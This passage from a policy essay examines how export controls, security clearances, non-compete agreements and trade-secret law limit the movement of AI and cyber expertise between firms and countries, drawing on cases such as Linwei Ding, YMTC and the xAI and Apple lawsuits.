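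Restrictions also make research less open. The people who can find a weakness in an old encryption method are often those best able to say what should replace it. One of Reuters' sources complained that the leading American labs were at a virtual standstill just as such weaknesses had become urgent. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly strict rules can slow research and put off talented applicants.

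Foreign staff would probably lose the most. In general, only American citizens can get a clearance. Non-citizens can occasionally get limited access, but not to Top Secret information. If the NSA's proposal became a rule, companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve the work for Americans. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research. Export rules can separately restrict what a company shows its foreign employees.

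The frontier labs don't publish how many of their researchers are foreign nationals. The best substitute is a study by MacroPolo, an American think tank, of researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Where someone took a first degree doesn't establish their nationality, and some of the Chinese graduates have since become American citizens. Even so, a citizens-only rule for all frontier research would probably exclude a large share of the best people in the field, while a rule for a few dozen cryptographers would exclude far fewer people.

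Any screening for spies also wrongly accuses many honest people, because spies are so rare. In 2003 America's National Research Council gave the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also wrongly flag 1,598 innocent people. Interviews and record checks may do better, but they face the same problem. If investigators treat relatives in China as a warning sign, most of the people they wrongly suspect will have Chinese families.

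An AI lab that drives away a good researcher through suspicion spreads her knowledge, just as a lab that fails to notice a spy does. American universities have some experience of such suspicion. The Justice Department charged a number of academics under the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, and later dropped several of the cases. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in 2023 that 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer, and thinking about leaving is much easier than doing it.

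Removing a scientist's clearance may have helped send expertise to a rival state before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, worked on American military projects during the Second World War but lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The government then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, before letting him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. Soviet engineers also helped that programme, so its progress was not due to Qian alone. He was already preparing to travel to China when the authorities stopped him, so his detention does not fully explain why he left. But he had applied for American citizenship the year before he lost his clearance, which suggests that he had planned to stay.

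## Can export rules reach what a person knows?

Export law is a milder way to protect knowledge than detaining the person who has it, as the American government did with Qian Xuesen. People may travel and change jobs, but some of what they tell foreigners, or do for them, counts as an export and needs a licence. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mainly cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

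### When talking counts as exporting

ITAR covers the "defence articles" on the US Munitions List, which include software as well as weapons. It also covers technical data, the information needed to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article. A blueprint and a phone call explaining the same design both count as technical data. An American generally needs the State Department's permission to share technical data with a foreigner, even one who works in the same building.

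*Defense service*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), defines the term to include helping foreigners with almost any stage in the life of a defence article, from design to destruction. It also includes supplying them with technical data and training their armed forces. The assistance provision matters most for tacit knowledge, because an engineer can fix a foreign missile without handing over a document or revealing a secret.

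The US Export Administration Regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. People can release it by showing someone the equipment or by talking. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An American company may therefore need a licence before one of its engineers explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague, unless the colleague has a green card.

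Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public. The EAR also exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists normally publish and share widely, unless the researchers have agreed to keep them secret for commercial or security reasons. ITAR exempts such research only at American universities. A frontier AI lab can't use either exemption for a training method it means to keep to itself. ITAR's definition of technical data also excludes the general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

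Training someone from a foreign military unit can count as a defence service under export rules, even if it covers only public information. Brown University's *Defense Services* therefore advises academics to be careful if they receive such a request.

In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of breaking export rules. He had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with data from an Air Force project to control drones with plasma (ionised gas). Universities often employ foreign students on research, but this contract concerned a weapon. A judge sentenced Roth to four years in prison.

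### Helping without exporting anything

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts the "support" that US persons give to certain foreign programmes, and it can apply even when nothing American crosses a border. US persons include citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Commerce began these restrictions in 1991 to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security added military intelligence in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021).

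According to the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, support includes "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such a programme. On that wording, an American who repairs the office computers of a Chinese military-intelligence unit needs a licence, which officials refuse by default.

The list of users is much narrower than the list of activities. Apart from weapons of mass destruction and missiles, the general ban covers only military intelligence, and only in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few states under heavier restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. It doesn't cover civilian spy services, such as China's Ministry of State Security, or any agency in the Gulf. To bring another case like the one settled in 2021 over work for the UAE, prosecutors would still have to rely mainly on ITAR.

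### One engineer's advice

Suppose Erin, an American who once worked for an intelligence agency and then for an AI lab, advises a private AI company in the Gulf. The export rules apply to her because she is American, in addition to any ban tied to her former job. The company asks her about four things.

The company first wants to use a training method from a conference paper. Erin doesn't need a licence to explain the paper or point out the company's mistakes.

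The company then asks Erin about a technique her old lab never published. This technology is subject to the EAR, but whether she needs a licence depends mainly on what the technology is for and who will get it. Commerce's control list includes technology for making advanced chips but has no general entry for methods of training AI models. So she probably doesn't need a licence unless she knows the company will use the technique for a forbidden purpose or pass it to a forbidden user. Her old lab may sue her, but export law does little to protect some of the knowledge the lab guards most closely.

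The third request is for help with software that chooses targets for armed drones. The software is very likely a defence article, so Erin needs the State Department's approval even if the company wrote all of it and she uses only textbook statistics. WorldECR's *New US guidance on defence services abroad* (2020) reports that the department's advice for Americans in her position consists of 14 questions and answers.

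Finally, the company wants a tool for breaking into phones. If the tool is an electronic system specially designed for intelligence work, helping to build it is a defence service. If it isn't, Commerce still controls the technology for developing it. An exception to Commerce's rules allows many cybersecurity exports, but Erin can't use it if she knows the customer will break into phones without their owners' permission. She needs a licence from one department or the other.

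| Erin's advice | Licence? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Published training method | No | She uses it to train a foreign military unit |
| Unpublished training technique | Probably not | She knows it will help a weapons programme or a forbidden user |
| Targeting software | Yes, from State | The software turns out to have no military design or purpose |
| Phone-intrusion tool | Yes, from State or Commerce | She is helping the company repair flaws in its own phones |

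Whether information counts as general skill or controlled technology depends on how closely it relates to a listed item. The EAR generally control only the part of the technology that is peculiarly responsible for the listed performance or function. Erin's sense of when a training run is going wrong would improve almost any model, so it isn't controlled as information. Whether her services are controlled depends on what she is helping to build and for whom. She can commit a crime by using the same judgement on the drone software that she legally uses on a chatbot.

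### Americans in Chinese chip companies

The clearest test of such rules on people began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department told all US persons that they needed a licence to ship certain items to advanced chip factories in China, or to service those items there, even if the items contained nothing American. The department used section 744.6, which lets it "inform" US persons that an activity might support a forbidden programme.

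The Wall Street Journal found that at least 43 senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies were American citizens, most of whom had worked in Silicon Valley first. The Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, had asked American staff in core technical jobs to leave. The Dutch toolmaker ASML also told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and the American firms Lam Research and KLA pulled engineers out of YMTC.

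Nobody has published a reliable count of the American executives and engineers who left Chinese chipmaking. A widely shared Twitter thread exaggerated when it claimed that every American in those jobs had resigned overnight.

The rule did not ban Americans from working for a Chinese chip company. Commerce explained within weeks that it was aimed at people who authorise deliveries, carry them out or service the equipment, not at clerical staff. "Items" can include technology, so an engineer who passed on a manufacturing recipe might still be caught. Many companies and employees seem to have avoided more work than the law required, understandably, since a mistake could lead to prosecution.

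In October 2023 Commerce refined the limits on US persons, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. The rule now exempts individuals working for companies based in the United States or a list of friendly countries, unless a parent company from China or another arms-embargoed country owns most of the business.

The lasting effect on the Chinese companies is hard to identify. YMTC lost access to much American equipment when the United States put it on the Entity List that December, so nobody can separate the effect of losing staff from the effect of losing machines. It still went on to sell some of the world's most advanced flash memory. Gerald Yin, the American citizen who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, stayed, and the company's next annual report gave his nationality as Chinese. This shows that a company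 could keep its founder by having him change nationality. AMEC's sales rose from about 4.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 9.1 billion in 2024. The company benefited because the controls pushed Chinese factories to buy local machines, so its growth doesn't show that American staff were unimportant.

The rule also did not cover people of other nationalities who had similar skills. Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, continued to lead technology development at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC made the advanced processor in a Huawei phone released in August 2023.

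No similar rule covers American AI researchers. An American doesn't need an export licence to join a Chinese company that makes ordinary chatbots, as long as she brings no controlled technology and doesn't know that her work will help a forbidden programme. The Commerce Department could try to "inform" researchers as it informed chip engineers, but it would have to argue that their work might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

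### The proposals of July 2024

In December 2022 Congress let the Commerce Department regulate Americans' help to foreign military, security and intelligence services in general. The Commerce and State Departments published matching proposals in July 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), would extend section 744.6 to armed forces and military production in arms-embargoed countries. It would also cover all intelligence services, military and civilian, in 45 countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. An American would need a licence even to run ordinary office IT for one of those services. Officials would presume refusal for China but judge Gulf applications case by case. The rule would also state that the limits do not apply to published information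 or the results of fundamental research.

A separate Commerce proposal covered police and other security forces and would control some facial-recognition systems, according to King & Spalding's *The US Departments of Commerce and State Issue Proposed Rules Expanding Controls*.

The State Department (2024) wanted to control paid help that "creates, supports, or improves intelligence activities", even if it involved no defence article. Payment could include lodging or a political favour. Under its proposal, a consultant who designed a foreign spy agency, as Richard Clarke's firm did for the Emirates, would clearly need permission. The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls help for foreign intelligence a "murky area" under the existing definition.

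Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Regulatory Agenda Previews USML Updates ITAR Changes* (2025) reported that defence companies found the State Department's text too unclear and broad, and complained that it would make slow licensing slower. Sidley's *US Department of Commerce Proposes Expansive New US Person Controls* (2024) points out that under Commerce's version, Americans would also have more checking to do before dealing with foreign customers. The complaint about breadth is fair, since "supports" could describe almost any useful work for a spy agency. But the State Department listed exceptions for translation, legal work, ordinary IT and teaching general principles, and said it did not mean to catch hobbyists who comment on satellite pictures of Ukraine. For someone like Erin, a broad rule with written exceptions may be easier to follow than the present one.

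Neither department had put its proposal into force by December 2026. The State Department missed its target of finishing by December 2025, and its definition of a defence service was unchanged in June 2026. The department's July agenda, as summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Imports, Exports Among Topics of Upcoming Trade-Related Rules*, no longer listed the 2024 proposal. It included a different one that would revise the definition of technical data and give defence services their own paragraphs in the munitions list. The White House received that text for review on 17 November, according to the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results*. The new text may bring back some of the 2024 wording, but the agenda describes only clarification and a new layout.

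Commerce still plans a rule on Americans' support for military and intelligence users, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* lists among those the department expected to issue within a year. The rule is listed as a new proposal, so a binding version is probably some way off, and it was not under White House review in early December.

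The State Department (2026) kept one existing control that matters for AI. Until 30 August 2028, the munitions list covers electronic systems specially designed for intelligence purposes that "analyze and produce information from" the electromagnetic spectrum. An AI system built to interpret intercepted calls could fall under this control, in which case helping a foreign agency build it would be a defence service.

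### The control on model weights

In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was mainly about chips, but it also put the weights of the most advanced AI models under export control for the first time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control on weights covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except those whose developers published the weights.

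Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of the export bureau told officials not to enforce it (Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). Commerce sent a final rule to the White House in February 2026 to carry out part of this, then withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

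The control was therefore still in the regulations in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Commerce planned to remove it by the end of September, and no rule to do so was under White House review in early December. The government has told exporters that it won't enforce the control.

Even if fully enforced, the control would have stopped a researcher from sending a model abroad, but not from moving there and explaining how her team trained it. Someone willing to steal a model would also be unlikely to apply for an export licence. The rule would have had more effect on law-abiding companies deciding where to store their model weights.

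### Intrusion software and Israeli know-how

Other countries also license knowledge. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 states about which arms and dual-use items to control. In December 2013 its members added items related to "intrusion software", which evades or defeats a device's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions. They listed the systems that create, deliver and control this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, so that vendors would need a licence but people could still travel abroad with an infected laptop.

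Security researchers objected that they can't report a flaw properly without explaining how to exploit it, and that the explanation could count as controlled technology. The US Commerce Department received almost 300 comments when it proposed an American version in 2015. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences.

The researchers were right about the first text. Commerce dropped its proposal, and in 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. The United States adopted the amended controls in 2022. These controls answer the main objection well, though a researcher without a lawyer may still keep quiet to be safe. The bigger weakness is that each member decides for itself which exports to allow. The Greek government, for example, helped to export Predator.

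Israel uses Wassenaar's lists, though it isn't a member. Its 2007 defence export law covers know-how as well as equipment, including how armed forces organise, train and fight. A company needs one licence to market such know-how abroad and another to export it, so a team of researchers bound for Singapore would have needed permission. In November 2021, after scandals over NSO's spyware, Israel cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, the newspaper Calcalist reported.

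Israeli law therefore lets officials control some expert advice that American officials may be unable to control when no defence article is involved. But Israel had approved many of the sales that caused the scandals, because it also used spyware to gain diplomatic support. Companies can also operate from other countries. Tal Dilian ran Intellexa from Cyprus and Greece, and in 2022 the head of Israel's defence ministry told The New York Times he was disturbed that Dilian, a veteran of Israeli intelligence units, was operating without oversight.

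### Free speech and distant suspects

Requiring a licence to explain something looks a lot like requiring a licence to speak, and American courts have taken this objection seriously. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The case concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online.

Courts have been more willing to accept limits on help for a particular foreign customer. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), an appeals court ruled that the government could restrict technical help to a French company, but only if the information related directly to a listed item and the exporter knew its intended use. The Supreme Court later upheld a ban on expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even about peaceful activities. A rule that stopped Erin from publishing a training method would therefore be much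 harder to defend than one that stopped her from advising a foreign army for money.

The government would struggle to catch her abroad, as it does with people who break the job bans. It mostly has to wait for a colleague to report her, or for her to travel to a country that will arrest her. The threat of arrest matters most to people who want to go home, which may be why so many Americans obeyed the 2022 chip rule quickly.

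Export rules can take a long time to enforce. Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot who became an Australian citizen, is accused of providing a defence service by training Chinese military pilots between 2010 and 2012, which he denies. American prosecutors charged him in 2017, Australian police arrested him in 2022, and Australia approved his extradition in December 2024. If the charges are true, the pilots he taught had ten years to train others before his arrest.

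## Do non-competes and trade-secret law slow the spread?

Export rules put few limits on moves between American companies. The main limits come from the engineer's employer. Anna, the former agency engineer who joined an American AI lab without needing permission, might face four such limits when she decides to leave.

A non-compete bars a departing employee from joining or founding a rival for a set time. Garden leave, as the British call it, keeps her on the payroll but away from the office until her notice runs out. A confidentiality agreement lets her take any job but forbids her to disclose or use the lab's private information. Trade-secret law applies even if she signed nothing. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

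| Tool | What it restrains | Who enforces it | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compete | Joining or founding a rival | The former employer, in a civil court | Months to two years |
| Paid leave | Starting any new job | The current employer | Weeks to a year |
| Confidentiality agreement | Disclosing or using private information | The former employer, in a civil court | Often indefinite |
| Trade-secret law | Taking, using or disclosing valuable secrets | The owner, or prosecutors in serious cases | As long as the secret lasts |

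Except in the occasional criminal case, the employer decides whether to take legal action, and it does so to protect its revenue. A lab has a strong reason to stop an employee from taking a training method to its closest competitor. If the employee joins a foreign defence ministry instead, the lab may lose no sales, and the non-compete probably doesn't apply because a ministry isn't a rival.

### Where employers can use non-competes

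California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 it has also treated them as void wherever the employee signed them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there, so many of the world's best-paid AI researchers can resign and start at a rival within days.

Most other American states enforce a non-compete if a court finds it reasonable. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide, estimating that they bound about 30 million workers. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule that August, two weeks before it was due to take effect, and held that the FTC had no power to make it. In September 2025, under new leadership, the FTC dropped its appeal and said it would challenge abusive non-competes case by case. Florida had just strengthened non-competes by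 letting employers keep well-paid staff from joining competitors for up to four years. In December 2026, whether a non-compete was enforceable still depended on the state.

British courts enforce non-competes that go no further than the employer reasonably needs. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes with some of its British staff, typically six months for people working on its Gemini models and a year for more senior researchers, and paying the staff during that time. Google said its contracts followed market standards and it used non-competes selectively. In 2023 the government promised to cap non-competes at three months, but it never passed the cap. Its successor began consulting in November 2025 on options that included a complete ban.

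If a researcher's training tricks halve in value every nine months, they retain 63% of that value after six months of paid leave. The leave therefore gives DeepMind some protection for its latest methods. It does much less to erode the researcher's judgement about experiments, although a year away from large training runs may weaken that too.

### Michigan's accident

Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, when it passed an antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used the repeal as a natural experiment in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). They followed inventors through American patent records, counting a job change when an inventor's new patent belonged to a different company, and compared Michigan with states that still refused to enforce non-competes.

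Inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers than those in the comparison states. The drop was larger among people with narrow technical specialities or skills tied to one firm. Nobody had planned the change in the law, so company lobbying is unlikely to explain the result. But patents show a move only when the inventor patents again, so someone who left research would look like someone who stayed with their employer.

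An 8% fall in the chance of leaving does little to protect a fact that one person can pass on. If ten people at a lab know an unpublished training trick, and each has a 10% chance of leaving for a rival in a given year, the chance that all ten stay is about 35%. Reducing each person's chance of leaving to 9.2% raises that to 38%. The 8% figure is an average that includes many people who hadn't signed a non-compete, so the effect on those who had must have been larger, and a lab that bound all ten would do somewhat better than this.

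Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer looked at the opposite case in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), using monthly government surveys from 1994 to 2001 to track college-educated men in the computer industry. On average, 1.95% changed employers each month. The rate in Silicon Valley was about 0.8 percentage points higher, or some 40%, and computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often. That fits the idea that California's law encourages job-hopping. But they found no such difference in other Californian industries, where the same law applies, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

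### Do restrained people stay put?

*Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that after 1985 inventors increasingly left Michigan for states that didn't enforce non-competes. The effect was strongest among those whose patents had the most influence and who collaborated most, the people a government worried about proliferation would most like to keep. The comparison with moves abroad is loose. Moving abroad can require a visa or a new language, which an engineer going from Detroit to California doesn't need, but an English court order is also harder to enforce in Abu Dhabi than in Manchester.

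For *The Firm Strikes Back* (2011), Marx surveyed 1,029 engineers and interviewed 52 people in one industry. People who had signed non-competes were more likely to take what Marx calls a career detour, leaving their speciality for a while to avoid a lawsuit. A detour slows the spread of know-how by wasting the person's skill. But it could also lead a phone-hacking specialist to an employer her old company doesn't regard as a competitor, such as a foreign police force.

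Stricter enforcement of non-competes seems to reduce innovation substantially. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei studied changes in state law and estimated that a typical move towards stricter enforcement led to 16–19% fewer patents over the following ten years. On the other hand, companies may invest more in research when staff can't leave with the results, and some studies do find that firms take on riskier projects. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, because labs now keep much of it secret. Even so, a general tightening of non-competes looks like a bad way to stop a few dangerous moves, because it would probably do a lot of harm to innovation and would miss most of those moves.

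### Linwei Ding's files

Even where a non-compete has no effect, prosecutors can act if a departing employee has taken trade secrets. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and the network cards that connect them.

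Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then founded his own in Shanghai. His pitch to investors was that he could copy Google's designs and adapt them to make a supercomputer for AI. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

Prosecutors charged Ding, a former Google engineer, with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Espionage carries a longer sentence and requires proof that the defendant intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts, which the Justice Department celebrated as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese state or knew that he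 would, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Ding had applied to a government talent scheme in Shanghai and written that he wanted to help China's computing infrastructure catch up. The judge found the theft proved, though he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

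The remaining counts carried up to ten years each. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years' supervision and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Both sides have appealed. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, the start-up programme that had given it seed money (MiraclePlus) and three firms linked to MiraclePlus (ABC News (2026), in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*). China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

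Sentences for copying files vary widely. Anthony Levandowski, who took self-driving car files from Google before joining Uber, got 18 months in 2020 for what the judge called "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the US Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned him five months later. Peter Williams got 87 months for selling Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker for cash. The exploits were ready to use, and that and the buyer explain much of the gap, but an engineer considering Ding's example might decide that the risk was worth taking.

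### AI companies in court

Lawyers told Law360 that AI companies have turned to trade-secret suits because engineers are scarce and other legal protection for AI methods is limited (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). The results so far depend heavily on whether the plaintiff can identify a file and connect it to the new employer.

Elon Musk's xAI had evidence against one engineer but very little against the company recruiting him. It sued the engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, which had hired eight former xAI staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, then dismissed a revised version in June without allowing another attempt. xAI had complained in the revised suit that OpenAI asked Li about past projects while recruiting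 him. Lin called such questions a "routine" part of hiring, and wrote that allowing the claim could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported that Li had also given a presentation to OpenAI, but that xAI failed to show it contained any secrets.

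Apple has done better against the same defendant. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI and two former employees, alleging that one of them had kept a company laptop and used a login flaw to download dozens of confidential hardware files (The Irish Times, *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft of*, 2026). After the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed material (AppleInsider, *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets*, 2026). It also agreed to have 14 employees' devices copied for forensic examination (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026).

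OpenAI countersued in November and accused Apple of getting OpenAI's secrets by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. It said 400 people had left Apple to join it and that Apple wanted to stop more from following (The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026)). OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, and the case hasn't reached trial. Even so, in a state without non-competes, the fear of such a lawsuit may keep people in their jobs almost as well as a contract would. The two companies are fighting over consumer gadgets, which no government would count as a dangerous capability.

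The third dispute tested an actual non-compete. Palantir sued three former employees over Percepta, an AI company two of them, Hirsh Jain and Radha Jain, had launched, and asked the court to bar Hirsh Jain from working there for 12 months. Palantir produced an email in which he said he was "down to pillage the best devs" (Bloomberg Law, *Palantir Poaching Suit Called ‘Scare’ Tactic by Ex-Employees* (2026)). In February 2026 a New York judge stopped the two founders from recruiting Palantir's employees while the case continued, and told the third defendant, Joanna Cohen, to respect her confidentiality agreement, but refused to enforce the non-competes for the time being (Carrier Management (2026)). He found them too broad, even though the evidence suggested that the defendants had mishandled company files (Moreno, *Judge Says Palantir Noncompete Language Is Too Restrictive* (2026)).

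The ban on recruiting former colleagues may do the most to slow the spread of a capability. Some of an organisation's know-how is held by the group rather than by any one person, and DarkMatter became dangerous by hiring a team. If a court lets an engineer leave but stops her from recruiting her colleagues, it restricts her much less than a non-compete does and still makes the team harder to rebuild elsewhere.

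### Why memory is harder to police

Copying leaves evidence, so Google could show which pages Ding uploaded and when. A court can also order someone to hand over a laptop or delete a folder. But nobody can log what Anna remembers or order her to forget it.

Trade-secret law can protect information that an employee has memorised, such as a recipe. But courts let people use their general skill and experience, and an employer has to say exactly which knowledge beyond that is its secret. An engineer's ability to tell when a training run is going wrong is general skill. Knowledge of which experiments failed can in principle be a trade secret, but a rival that skips those experiments leaves no evidence that it used the secret.

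Some American courts once stopped people from taking jobs in which they would inevitably use their former employer's trade secrets. In 1995 an appeals court kept a PepsiCo manager out of a post at Quaker for about five months on that ground. California's courts reject this reasoning. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 bars judges from blocking a new job outright, and any conditions they set must rest on evidence of a threat, not "merely on the information the person knows".

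Proof is even harder in AI cases. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, asks how xAI could ever have shown that a particular stolen file or method shaped an OpenAI model. A stolen chip design is visible in the chip, but a training method's effect is hard to isolate because many other choices also shape the model's billions of numbers. Internal emails and experiment logs might reveal that the method was used, but the plaintiff sees them only if the case survives long enough, and xAI's did not.

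If Ding had resigned in 2022, taken nothing and rebuilt what he could from memory in Shanghai, Google would have had very little recourse under trade-secret law. He would also have had less information to use, since few people can remember 2,000 pages about a supercomputer.

### When the former employer is a spy agency

Anna never signed a non-compete with the agency that trained her, because American intelligence agencies do not use them for staff who move to private companies at home. She must still keep the agency's secrets and wait 30 months before working for a foreign government. The agency also has no sales to protect, so it lacks the commercial motive that leads Apple or Palantir to sue.

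An AI lab that hires a woman from a state security agency can sue over its own methods, but her skill at finding flaws in phones isn't the lab's secret, because she learned it at the agency. When a rival hires her two years later, she takes that skill with her, and no one with a legal claim has any reason to object. If she leaves the agency in January 2027 and the lab in the summer of 2029, her waiting period before she can work for most foreign governments will also have ended.

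The spyware market grew through second and third moves like this. Israeli labour courts have been reluctant to enforce non-competes since a 1999 ruling about an employee who moved between two network-security firms. NSO could therefore do little to stop its staff from founding Quadream and Interionet unless it could show that they had taken something. A non-compete might have delayed those companies, but NSO would have been protecting its own market share. It had no reason to care whether a new vendor sold to worse customers, unless it wanted those customers itself.

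CyberPoint had a better reason to object when DarkMatter took over its Emirati contract and hired many of its employees. But it would have had to sue people its client wanted to keep, over work in Abu Dhabi.

Governments could write a paid restraint on departing staff into their contracts with companies such as Trenchant, and fund it themselves. A year's paid leave for the few people who know the newest exploits would cover much of the exploits' useful life, and would cost less than losing one exploit to a foreign broker. The government would need the right to enforce the restraint itself, because the contractor might prefer to save its money. A year's leave would make little difference for people valued mainly for their ability to find new flaws.
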